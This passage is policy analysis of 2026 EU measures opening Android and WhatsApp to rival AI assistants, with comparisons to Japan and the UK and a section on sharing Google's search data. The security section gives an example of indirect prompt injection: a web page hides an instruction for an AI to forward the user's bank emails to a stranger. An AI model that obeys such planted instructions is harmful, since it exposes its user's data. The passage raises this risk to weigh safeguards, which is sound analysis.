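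The exception does not mention disclosure to rivals. A court that ordered such disclosure after a violation could say it was correcting illegal conduct rather than setting a condition for sale, but the text leaves that open to dispute. The EU's agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom avoid this problem by expressly preserving orders that remedy breaches of competition law.

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source-code protections and its proposals on the free movement of data in the World Trade Organization's digital trade negotiations. The US Trade Representative said that Congress needed freedom to decide how to regulate large technology companies. Businesses objected that other governments would feel freer to demand American companies' secrets. Both concerns are reasonable, but a treaty can largely meet them by allowing confidential inspection and competition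 remedies while banning demands for code as a condition of entering a market. The withdrawal did not cancel the agreement with Mexico and Canada.

### When code is the right thing to ask for

Publishing source code can expose a rule that its owner has denied or forgotten, such as a bonus for the company's own bids. It does not prove that the company runs the published version, and it leaves out the settings and data that also affect each result. Two publishers could use identical auction code and get different winners because their direct deals differ. To find out whether DFP favours AdX, an auditor would do better to start with complete records of bids and outcomes, then submit test bids that differ only in the exchange they come from. If the results favoured AdX, the code could help explain why.

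Researchers at West Virginia University found signs of Volkswagen's emissions fraud without needing the engine software. In 2013 they drove its diesel cars on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at many times the legal limit, although the cars passed laboratory tests. Other researchers later found the code that recognised test conditions and adjusted the emissions controls. Reading code first makes more sense when an inspector suspects that it contains a rule ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger.

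A rival that only needs to connect to a program is better off with a specification of its interface than with its source code, and a specification also leaves the owner free to improve the program. Disclosing source code has greater drawbacks, but it is worthwhile when others must run or modify the program without its owner, for instance because the owner is abandoning it and customers cannot easily replace it. They would also need the program's data, enough engineers to maintain it and, for an AI model, the weights.

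## What must Android open to rival AI assistants?

Anyone can read much of Android's source code. After repeatedly failing to make their Android app respond to a spoken name, Home Assistant's developers read the code and found the function they needed. The Open Home Foundation reports that they still could not use it, because phones let only Google and the manufacturer call it. The European Commission's order of 16 July 2026 removes that barrier on Android phones, which about 60% of European mobile users have.

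The European Commission divides the 11 features in its order into four groups. An assistant has to hear the user (invocation), understand the request (context), carry it out (actions) and have the computing power to do so (resources). Ordering a meal, one of the Commission's examples, needs all four. Suppose someone washing up, with their phone across the room, asks a rival assistant to order dinner from a Thai restaurant, "as usual".

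### Invocation

The phone must first detect the assistant's name, which Android does in two stages. A small sound model runs continuously on a digital signal processor, a chip that processes audio using a fraction of the main processor's power. The model runs in an isolated process that has no network connection and cannot pass on any audio until it detects a possible match. A stronger model on the main processor then checks the match.

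Home Assistant had to run its own detector on the main processor instead. Battery use rose from about 1% to 15%, and the green dot that warns of an active microphone stayed on permanently. The app also had to be the phone's default assistant, because Android would not otherwise keep it running after a restart. Users who made that change lost Gemini. Under the decision, Google must let rivals load their own sound models onto the chip and run their own second check. Their wake words must also work with the screen off and in battery-saving mode.

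The other invocation feature is a long press on the home button or navigation bar, which opened Gemini or Google's Circle to Search and sent it the contents of the screen. A user looking at a photo of a curry could ask Gemini about it immediately, while a rival's app would open without receiving the photo. Google can no longer reserve this gesture for its own services.

### Context

To understand "as usual", an assistant must be able to look up earlier orders, which may be in a delivery app or in emailed receipts. Gemini could search such records through AppSearch, a central index of data that apps store on the phone. Scott Morton explains that Google tied AppSearch to the default-assistant role. Only one assistant can hold that role, so a rival could not use the index alongside Gemini. The decision removes this condition, so rivals will be able to search data that apps store on the phone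 if the app and the user have chosen to share it with assistants.

A second feature, context-aware intelligence, lets an assistant offer help before the user asks. Google already does this, for example by showing a flight number from an email when the user's partner asks about it in a message. Google must give rivals the same inputs, including screen contents and location, along with the processing to interpret them and access to the places on the screen where suggestions appear. The third feature is ambient data, the live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. An assistant could use it to recognise a smoke alarm or guide someone through a menu on the screen. Rivals will get this data under the same consent rules as Google.

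App developers may have less choice than the condition about sharing suggests. *European Commission* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, interprets the measures to mean that an app such as Slack cannot share its data with Gemini alone. If so, a developer who trusts only one assistant must share data with all of them or none. This would stop Google from signing exclusive deals for data, but it would also take a security decision away from the company that holds the data.

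### Actions

The assistant now has to place the order, which it can do in two ways. If the delivery app publishes its functions, the assistant can call them directly. Android's system for this is App Functions, and the Commission calls this kind of access structured on-device integration. Developers choose which tasks to offer, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting. Google must also open its Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone apps this way.

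Many apps publish no such functions. In those apps, Gemini could use Computer Control, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and imitates a person's taps. It could find the restaurant, add the usual dish and pay while the user did something else on the phone. Google kept this screen automation for its own services and must now share it. The third feature in this group, system integration, lets a rival control the phone's settings, for example to turn off Bluetooth, dim the display or pause music.

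### Resources

When an assistant places an order in the background, the phone may suspend the app before the order is complete. Google must therefore apply the same background-execution rules to rivals' apps as to its own. It must also let rivals install AI models that run on the phone, and give those models the same access to the hardware as its own. Local models respond faster, work without a connection and can keep personal data off the company's servers.

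The last feature concerns Google's own on-device models, including Gemini Nano. Scott Morton, writing about the April draft, described these models as reserved for Google's services. According to the Commission's account of the final decision, outside apps could already call them, and the decision guarantees rivals equal performance. Rivals receive the models' outputs but do not get access to their weights.

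Small shortfalls in the four groups compound. If a rival assistant completed each of the four stages of the dinner order nine times in ten, it would complete only about two orders in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). If it could not operate the delivery app, it would complete none, even if the other three stages worked perfectly. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, concludes that a gap at any one stage would make fair competition unrealistic.

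That is true of tasks like the dinner order, but many uses of an assistant need much less. Google points out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and similar services as ordinary apps on Android every day. Someone who wants a recipe or a letter can open the app and type. The decision matters most for assistants that act on the user's behalf, a market that is still forming.

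### General terms and dates

The connections must be as effective as those Google's own services use. The Open Home Foundation reports that this includes ease of use, speed and energy consumption. Google cannot hide the option behind extra settings or warnings, or require a rival to become the default assistant first. The free access also covers other manufacturers' phones, and Google, not those manufacturers, must do the engineering. Manufacturers do not have to add hardware, so a phone without the low-power audio chip will not gain efficient wake-word detection. They can still preinstall an assistant and accept payment for making it the default.

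Google must share new functions immediately only if they fall within the 11 features, so the decision does not cover an entirely new kind of feature for Gemini. The general duty in Article 6(7) would still apply, but settling what it requires could take another proceeding, and this one lasted almost six months.

Google must make most of the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It can wait until Android 19, and 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Until then, a user who wants to call a rival by name may have to give up "Hey Google". Many people would hesitate to do that for an assistant they had never tried, so the extra year favours Gemini. Scott Morton considers the right to use several wake words important because it weakens the power of a single default, which Google used to protect its position in search.

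In April, the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* asked developers and phone makers whether the draft's deadlines were achievable. The final terms are looser than the draft's in several respects.

| | Draft, April 2026 | Decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home button and access to app data | By 1 January 2027 | By 1 August 2027 |
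| Wake words | Rivals' sound models by 1 January 2027, words chosen by the user by 1 July 2027 | By 1 August 2027, several assistants at once by 1 August 2028 |
| How rivals load a sound model | Through an API | By any method that works |
| Certification of assistants | No such scheme | Allowed for five features |
| Google's progress reports | A public version of each | A public version of the final report on each feature, others if the Commission asks |

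*Keeping the Gate* criticises the change in the third row. Anyone can check a documented API by calling it and comparing its behaviour with the description. Under a general duty to provide an "ability", the Commission has to run tests to find out whether rivals get what Gemini gets. *All for one and one for none*, an earlier Wolters Kluwer piece by the same commentator, noted that the draft already lacked measurable targets for the wake word. By contrast, the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple's iPhone software set figures for the speed and delay of one wireless connection.

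A fully documented API can still be slow, though, so naming one would not solve the problem on its own. A duty to match Gemini's results covers any delay, if someone measures it. The Commission could publish a few simple tests, such as the time from the spoken name to the assistant's first response and the battery used in a day of listening. Google must send the Commission regular reports over the next two years, but fewer of them will be public, so outside developers will have less chance to spot a problem before release.

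### Certification for the five sensitive features

Google may set conditions on access to five features: central access to app data, context-aware intelligence, structured integration with apps, screen automation and system integration. The conditions must concern privacy, security or the integrity of the system, and apply equally to everyone. Google cannot add commercial ones. The scheme runs as follows:

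1. By 1 February 2027 Google publishes draft terms, on which the Commission and other companies can comment.
2. By 1 May 2027 it publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications.
3. Each applicant receives a decision within four weeks.
4. Google must make the features available by 1 August 2027.

A company that applied on the first day would have an answer by 29 May. If rejected, it would have nine weeks before the August deadline, enough for two more attempts if it could fix the faults almost immediately. A small developer that learned in May that it needed a security audit would probably miss the launch.

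Applicants can seek certification from Google or from an independent certifier. *Keeping the Gate* reports that they must show, among other things, that their assistant has advanced reasoning abilities and is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". They must also keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring their product. The paper objects that nobody can check these criteria the way an engineer checks a permission or an API call. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users.

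The five features are also the ones a rival most needs. Without them, the assistant in the kitchen could hear the request and perhaps see the screen, but it could not search old orders centrally or operate the delivery app. To reach this part of the market, Google's competitors would depend on a process that Google designed. The four-week limit and the ban on commercial conditions prevent the most obvious abuses, but they do little to stop Google from interpreting a vague criterion strictly for others.

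Google complains that it has too little control. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run Android's security work at Google, object that an independent certifier could admit an assistant without any oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer. They want Google to have the final decision on approval, suspension and revocation. Twelve outside security specialists also signed the post. *Keeping the Gate* describes a role for Google in choosing certifiers, which is compatible with part of this complaint because Google could approve a certifier without reviewing each assistant. The two accounts conflict on who can withdraw a certificate.

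Kleidermacher and Liderman raise two further points that the Commission's summary does not address. First, ambient data is not among the five features, so an app could seek continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. Second, users must be able to bypass the certification requirement, even for screen automation. A bypass protects people who want to run an assistant they built themselves, which matters to a project like Home Assistant, but a scammer could also persuade a victim to use it.

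### How dangerous a third-party assistant could be

Security specialists worry most about indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an AI agent. Suppose the Thai restaurant's page contained an invisible instruction for any AI to forward the user's latest bank emails to a stranger. An assistant confined to its own app might produce a strange answer, but one that could read the screen, search the mail and send messages might carry out the instruction. The danger comes from combining these abilities, which is also what makes the assistant useful.

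Kleidermacher and Liderman cite fraud figures to support their case, including $442 billion lost to scams worldwide in a year. These figures are evidence of how attractive phones are to criminals, but they do not measure harm from assistants with system access, so they cannot be used to estimate how much harm the decision would add. The risk applies to Gemini as well as its rivals, because Gemini has the same powers and reads the same web pages.

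In its response to the April draft, Apple (2026) argued more broadly that the draft reduced protection to consent screens, and that users cannot sensibly manage permissions that several assistants hold at once and use continuously. It added that encryption cannot protect data from a program that already has permission to read it. Apple also objected that Google would have no way to exclude a company it knew was misbehaving. The final decision partly addresses this last objection with the certificates and the power of suspension.

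Consent screens can also obstruct rivals. Scott Morton notes that platforms have defeated earlier remedies by surrounding the user's choice with burdensome permissions and warnings. The decision tries to prevent this by applying the same consent rules to rivals as to Google. If Gemini can search a user's email after asking one clear question, a rival should not have to ask six. This gives Google a reason to shorten its own consent screens, which would help competitors but leave users less informed about every assistant.

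The Open Home Foundation replies that Google's services already use these capabilities, and that users can see when a service is listening and can revoke its access. Its strongest evidence is wake-word detection, where Google's restriction made rivals' products less private. Because Google blocked access to the isolated audio chip, Home Assistant needed full access to the microphone, and users had to trust it not to misuse that access. Opening the chip lets the operating system guarantee that no audio leaves before the wake word. This privacy argument does not apply to screen automation, which gives a rival powers it did not have before.

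Officials and critics have tended to focus on Google's motives for objecting. *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) presents the objections as a lobbying strategy. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, published on the day of the decision, accused the Commission of discounting extensive evidence of harm. The next day Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*), but no security measure justifies that much confidence.

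Bologa (2026) takes a more useful approach in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*. A company's objection may be true even if the company has a commercial interest in making it, so regulators should test each claim and be prepared to accept it. They should also examine the safeguards the company applies to its own assistant, for example by putting Gemini through the same certification tests as its competitors and having an independent body mark the results. If Gemini failed a test, that would mean either that the test was too strict or that Google had something to fix.

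A public standard could end Google's control over certification. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing published before the decision, proposed open access to ordinary app functions and certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep access to the system. The final scheme is similar, except that Google writes the terms. But a public test for agents barely exists. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that the European standards body ETSI published its first baseline security standard for AI only in December 2025, and that it does not cover risks specific to agents. Until a better standard exists, somebody has to set the criteria, and the consultation in February 2027 is the best opportunity to make them specific.

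Apple suggested a different design. The operating system would have its own trusted agent, and a rival assistant would send requests to it instead of handling the data directly. If a user asked the rival to order their usual dinner, it would pass on the request, and the system's agent would look up the old order and place a new one. This would keep the rival out of the user's mailbox. However, the platform owner's agent would then handle most of the tasks that make an assistant useful, and a rival could hardly perform better than the agent it relied on.

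### The Apple decision of March 2025

The Commission first used this procedure against Apple. On 19 March 2025 it specified how iOS, the iPhone's operating system, must work with other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. It interpreted Article 6(7) strictly. According to *Keeping the Gate*, the Commission held that a gatekeeper cannot choose which third parties benefit, and that lawmakers had rejected case-by-case assessment. It also found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as defences but allowed only integrity. Apple could not justify a restriction by claiming that outsiders were less trustworthy, because trust is a "subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control".

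*Keeping the Gate* sees a blatant contradiction with the Android scheme, which lets Google assess individual companies on criteria close to trustworthiness. It suggests that the Commission probably considers AI agents riskier than watches and headphones. That seems reasonable, since an agent could move money out of a user's bank account and headphones cannot. But the same legal provision applies to both, so the Commission will have to explain why certification is strictly necessary to protect the system's integrity. When the piece appeared on 22 July, the Commission had published the Android measures but not its full reasoning.

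At the end of May 2025, Apple asked the EU's General Court to annul that year's decision. A ruling on what "integrity" covers would also affect the Android scheme. A broad reading would help Google defend strict certification, while a narrow one would give rivals grounds to challenge it.

On 28 September 2026 Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part (case T-639/26). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, listed no further step at the start of December. The action does not automatically suspend the decision, so the 2027 deadlines still apply unless the court orders otherwise. Google may therefore have to build and release the connections before the court decides whether the Commission was entitled to demand them.

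### Whether rivals will use the access

Scott Morton's assessment for Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, is the most favourable by an independent economist. She judged the April draft well targeted and predicted that it would prevent Google from monopolising AI services if the Commission finalised and enforced it as written. She also expects it to attract investment in European start-ups by guaranteeing them access to Android users. European companies receive only 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, against 61% for American ones.

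The Commission changed the draft before finalising it, and the later deadlines and the certification scheme both weaken her prediction. The argument about investment is also weaker than it seems, because an American company can use the same access to reach European customers without moving to Europe. The decision therefore gives companies more reason to sell in Europe than to locate there.

Daring Fireball predicts that Google will probably spend years building the connections and no major assistant will use them, because they will exist on only one operating system in one region. It cites the interfaces Apple built so that browsers on European iPhones could use their own engines, the software that draws web pages. No company had released such a browser. That precedent is a reason for concern, but a browser maker has to rebuild and maintain an entire engine for the iPhone, while the developer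 of an assistant that already runs on Android only needs to add some calls to the system. Home Assistant already plans to use the low-power chip on phones with Android 18 and keep its existing method on other phones.

The blog also warns that Google could avoid sharing by removing Gemini's deep integration from European phones, though it doubts that the decision permits this. Removing functions that people already use would be unpopular, so it is easier to withhold a new product. Apple did this in June 2026, when it announced that the new AI version of Siri would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's system updates and blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay.

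Apple's plans also expose a gap in the Android decision. The new Siri relies on models based on Google's Gemini, for which Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year. If rivals could not reach iPhone users on equal terms, Gemini would have an advantage on both of Europe's main phone systems. Scott Morton therefore wants a separate investigation of the partnership. She argues that Apple cannot escape Article 6(7) by using another company's model, since Apple still controls which iPhone functions the model can use.

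### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act, fully in force since December 2025, also obliges Apple and Google to let other companies' software use operating-system functions as effectively as their own software can. But it expressly allows restrictions to protect cybersecurity, privacy or young people, if the company could not achieve the same aim by less restrictive means. A Japanese regulator could therefore consider the dangers of screen automation without having to decide whether they threaten the system's "integrity".

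The United Kingdom has gone less far. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Apple and Google as having strategic market status, which allows it to impose rules on how they run their mobile platforms. The CMA found that users rarely switch between the two and that AI was unlikely to end the companies' market power. It has so far relied on commitments, including one described in its *Apple's mobile platform* that lets developers request access to features of Apple's operating system. A British developer can ask for access to the iPhone's equivalent of the wake-word chip, but the UK has no list of 11 features that Apple must provide by a fixed date.

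## Must a messaging service carry rival chatbots?

The Digital Markets Act does not give chatbots the right to operate inside a messaging app, so when Meta shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, regulators had to use ordinary competition law. Competition cases usually take years. Italy's competition authority and then the European Commission avoided the wait by imposing interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation.

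### How an assistant reaches people on WhatsApp

Companies can exchange messages with WhatsApp users through the WhatsApp for Business API. An AI assistant connected this way appears in the app as a contact, so the user does not have to install another app. When someone sends it a question, WhatsApp passes the message to the assistant's server, a model writes the answer, and the API delivers it to the chat.

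For 24 hours after each message from a user, a company can reply freely with what Meta calls service messages. At other times, it can send only template messages, such as delivery notices and advertisements, which Meta charges for. An airline needs both kinds, but an assistant that only answers questions can manage with service messages.

Meta opened the WhatsApp API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026), which draws on the full text of the Commission's decision. The assistant Luzia launched on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies, so they could hold unlimited conversations on WhatsApp for free. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp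 by October 2025, according to an OpenAI notice cited in WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

### The ban and the return for a fee

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its business terms to exclude companies whose main product on WhatsApp was a general-purpose assistant. New providers lost access immediately, and existing ones had until 15 January 2026. A travel company could still use AI to answer questions about bookings. 9to5Mac reported that the terms let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which technologies counted. Meta AI, which Meta had added to WhatsApp in Europe earlier that year, would be the only general assistant left.

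Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened the case in November and then imposed interim measures against the new terms, as *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* recounts. The authority's reasoning closely followed the *Android Auto* judgment. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* quotes the authority describing WhatsApp as digital infrastructure that Meta had developed for others as well as itself.

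The Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025, after complaints from the developer of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor. The case at first covered the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, which the Commission added in April 2026. In February 2026 the Commission warned Meta that it might impose interim measures. On 4 March Meta replaced the ban with a charge for every reply. The Commission objected in April that the charge had much the same effect as the ban. Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May while they discussed a settlement.

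Despite the talks, the Commission ordered Meta on 9 June to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies.

### What the fee would have cost

The fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country. In the example on Meta's pricing page, a user sends one prompt and the assistant answers in three messages, which incurs three charges. That answer would have cost between 15 and 40 cents.

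If a user asks two questions a day and the assistant answers each in one message, the month's 60 replies would cost its provider €2.94 at the lowest rate and €7.94 at the highest. If one user in twenty pays €20 a month for a subscription and the rest pay nothing, the provider earns an average of €1 per user and loses at least €1.94 per user each month before paying for computing power. To cover the messaging fee alone, it would need about 15% of users to subscribe in the cheapest country and 40% in the most expensive. With one subscriber in twenty, revenue would cover a fee of at most about 1.7 cents per message.

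In March, Meta charged these rates only to companies that competed with Meta AI. A copy of its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) from that month confirms that other businesses still sent replies free during the 24-hour window. Even an airline that sells a €200 ticket after ten messages, and would hardly notice the rates, did not have to pay them.

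In her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the EU's competition chief called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, noted that she gave no details. The example supports her claim for an assistant with mostly free users, though a service that sold only subscriptions might have survived in countries where the fee was lower. A further test would be whether Meta AI could remain free if it had to earn enough to cover the same fee for each reply.

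The size of the fee mattered because the Commission treated the fee as "equivalent to a refusal to provide access", and a small charge would have been harder to describe that way. But the Commission did not say what charge would have been lawful, which is the same gap the Microsoft order left. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under the EU's ban on abuse of dominance that set the price of access at zero. If Meta may eventually charge, the final decision should at least explain how to calculate the price.

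### The test for a temporary order

The Commission can impose interim measures under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on competition procedure. It must show:

1. a violation of competition law at first sight, which requires less proof than a final decision;
2. an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

Interim measures must also be proportionate. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* describes this requirement as a balance of interests and says the power to impose them is rarely used because the legal threshold is high.

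The WhatsApp order is only the second under the regulation. The first, in 2019, concerned the chipmaker Broadcom. Earlier, in 2001, the Commission ordered IMS Health to license its map of German pharmaceutical sales areas, but the EU court suspended the order within months because the legal case was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew it. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this experience helps explain why the Commission waited almost two decades to try again.

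To establish a violation, the Commission had to show dominance and abuse. It found that Meta had probably dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe explains that this finding rested on WhatsApp's large user base and strong network effects. The abuse was Meta's refusal to give AI assistants access to an API that it had developed for outside companies and already opened to them.

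This reasoning depends on *Android Auto*, under which a rival need not show that access is indispensable. Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites the judgment. In older cases where a dominant company stopped supplying a customer, the Commission treated the earlier supply as one fact within the usual test for refusals, but in the WhatsApp case it used the earlier access to help decide which test applied. Steptoe, writing before the full decision was public, expected the outcome to depend on whether WhatsApp was indispensable to assistants. If the EU courts apply the stricter test, which requires indispensability, the Commission's case will be much weaker.

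The evidence of irreparable harm is less convincing than the evidence of exclusion. The Commission argued that smaller companies could still challenge large ones, but that the market might tip towards a few winners before the investigation ended. A company whose assistant loses users also loses revenue and the chance to learn from their questions, and a court cannot restore these several years later. Such harm is plausible for Luzia, which built its audience on WhatsApp, but less so for ChatGPT, because OpenAI could direct its WhatsApp users to ChatGPT's own app, which was already popular.

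The balance of interests still favours an order. If the Commission turns out to be wrong, Meta will have lost some fees, which can be estimated. The loss would be less than the fees on all the messages it carried free, because many assistants would have left WhatsApp rather than pay. Ribera also pointed out that Meta did not have to design anything, since it only had to return to its earlier practice.

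### How the Commission answered Meta

Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that their traffic strained its systems, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published on 20 October 2026, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

People can also reach an assistant through a website, an app store or, from 2027, the functions that Google must open on Android. These alternatives would have given Meta a strong defence under the indispensability test, but the Commission used a test under which Meta's conduct only had to be capable of excluding competitors by means other than competition on the merits. The developer of a new assistant may find it much easier to persuade someone to message a contact than to install an app, so losing WhatsApp can hold the assistant back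 even if other routes remain.

Meta's technical complaint has some basis. A company spokesperson, quoted in PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*, said that chatbots had greatly increased message volume and needed a kind of support the company was not equipped to give. Someone discussing a school essay with an assistant may well exchange more messages in an evening than with an airline in a year. But a limit on traffic or a charge based on actual costs would deal with that problem without a ban. Meta's willingness to carry the same traffic for a fee also suggests that its systems could handle it.

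Meta's objection to free-riding has grown stronger since the order. In April a Meta representative told Mobile World Live (*EU warns Meta on WhatsApp AI fee policy*) that a small French bakery taking croissant orders would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI". The bakery's replies to customers were free then, so it would have paid only for other kinds of message. On 1 October 2026 Meta began charging businesses for replies, except AI companies in Europe, because the order keeps them on the terms that applied a year earlier. A bakery may now pay for a message that OpenAI could send free, and the Commission should have to justify that difference if it lasts until 2029.

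The Commission could let Meta charge assistants the ordinary business rate. This would end the special treatment, but assistants send so many more messages than other businesses that a high rate could still drive them out, even though it looked neutral. A charge tied to the cost of carrying a message would avoid both problems, though the Commission would have to work out that cost.

The Commission found that Meta had already made its investment when it chose to open the API, and could not later argue that access discouraged it from investing. This reasoning is persuasive for money already spent, but companies also plan around how they expect regulators to treat them. A dominant company that starts with free access may find it hard to stop, so one that wants to try a new use of its platform now has a reason to charge from the first day or limit the trial in writing.

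### Where access stands

The order lasts until the Commission closes the investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, says the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. Filing the appeal did not suspend the order, as was also the case with Google's Android challenge.

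Meta admits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it, so access and price now depend on the user's country. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, moved against the ban in January 2026, and its Turkish counterpart followed in May with an interim measure. Meta's pricing page, updated on 15 October, gives these terms for replies from AI companies:

| Users in | Meta charged | Free |
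|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 February to 12 May 2026 | Since 13 May 2026 |
| Rest of the European Economic Area | 11 March to 12 May 2026 | Since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Since 11 March 2026 | No |
| Türkiye | No | Since 15 October 2026 |

Brazil could provide evidence for the European case. If assistants keep growing there while paying for each reply, it will be harder to argue that a comparable fee amounts to a ban. If they leave Brazil but stay in Europe, the Commission's view will look stronger. Free access in Europe did not immediately bring back the largest providers. WABetaInfo reported in June that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had confirmed a return. Small companies without another large audience have more reason to come back.

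### The duty to connect rival messengers

The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services. Under Article 7, someone using another service can exchange messages with a WhatsApp user without opening a WhatsApp account. Steptoe explains that this did not fit the chatbot case, because an AI assistant is meant to answer WhatsApp's users and is not a rival communications provider. The Commission also could not impose interim measures under the Act, because that requires an apparent breach of one of the Act's duties.

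Article 7 applies only when another provider asks to connect. The gatekeeper must publish its technical terms, make the connection free of charge, and normally have it working within three months of a request. The duty first covered messages and files between two people. It extended to groups two years after the Commission designated the service, and will extend to voice and video calls after four years. For WhatsApp, which the Commission designated in September 2023, calls are due in September 2027.

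The connection must preserve the gatekeeper's level of security, including end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. Both apps need compatible ways to exchange keys and confirm who holds them. Meta asks other services to use the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp uses, or to prove that their own encryption is as secure. A chatbot avoids most of this difficulty because it is the recipient, so there is no second messaging service whose encryption must match WhatsApp's. The chatbot's operator has to read the question to answer it.

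Take-up has been slow. The duty applied from March 2024, but Meta did not announce the first services that would connect until November 2025. They were two small newcomers, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, which compete on privacy, had refused because they did not want to depend on WhatsApp's handling of their users' data. WhatsApp users must also opt in to messages from other services, which limits what a newcomer gains. In the earlier example of an incumbent with 90 million users, a full connection gave the entrant's users 9 extra points of value. If only 5% of the incumbent's users switched the connection on, the gain would be 0.45 points.

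A small messenger may also attract fewer new users if it connects to WhatsApp, because its users' friends have less reason to install it once they can reply from WhatsApp. Most people can already install a second messenger free, so a connection saves them little trouble. With telephone networks, by contrast, a second line cost money, and a company could hardly sell a service without interconnection.

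An assistant is a complement to WhatsApp because it makes the messenger more useful without replacing it. Once it has access, it can reach users immediately, without requiring them to change a setting or competitors to agree on encryption. Meta also had reason to welcome assistants until it had its own to promote. A duty to carry complements is therefore easier to enforce and more likely to attract users, but it does not weaken WhatsApp's dominance in messaging and may strengthen it, since a messenger that offers every popular assistant is harder to leave.

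Connecting direct rivals could weaken that hold, but only if enough rivals and users want the connection. The Act required the Commission to consider extending Article 7 to social networks, and it decided against doing so in its 2026 review. Two small messengers had given it little evidence that an extension would work. Social networks would also be harder to connect than messengers, because their users share posts, comments and friend lists with many people at once, and each service would have to respect the others' rules on who may see them.

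## Why must Google share search data with AI companies?

An assistant available on Android or WhatsApp still needs current information. A language model is trained on text gathered up to a certain date, which doesn't cover today's train delays or a restaurant that closed last month. Developers therefore use grounding, in which the assistant looks up relevant pages and bases its answer on them. The answer can only be as good as the search results, and Google has far more material for building a search engine than anyone else. An American court and the European Commission have both ordered Google to share some of that material with competitors, including companies that make chatbots.

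### What an assistant gains from search data

A search engine keeps an index, a database of the web pages it has visited, or "crawled". An AI assistant that relies on the index will probably never find a page that is missing from it. The engine also records what people searched for, which results they clicked and how quickly they returned to the results page, which shows whether a result satisfied them.

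Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, September 2025), which explains the American order, describes what the industry calls the 80–20 problem. A new company can fairly quickly build an index that answers about 80% of queries. The other 20% are so specific that the company may not know the right page exists. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, estimated that slightly more than half of what its users want depends on these rare queries, known as the long tail.

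Clicks also show what people mean by a query. People who search for "US Open" in June probably want golf, and in September they want tennis. A search engine with many users detects the change as soon as they start choosing different results.

In search, as with AI models, more use produces more data, which improves quality and attracts more use. Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of its main ranking systems uses 13 months of queries and clicks, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. In a one-week sample of 3.7 million different phrases searched on the two engines, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

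### How soon extra data stops helping

Suppose 60% of the people who enter a certain query prefer page A and 40% prefer page B. An engine that ranks the page with more clicks first would get the order wrong about 27% of the time after 10 clicks, but only about 2% of the time after 100. After 1,000 clicks it would almost never be wrong, so another million would barely improve the ranking for that query. A large engine's advantage therefore lies mainly in queries that a smaller one has received only a few times or never.

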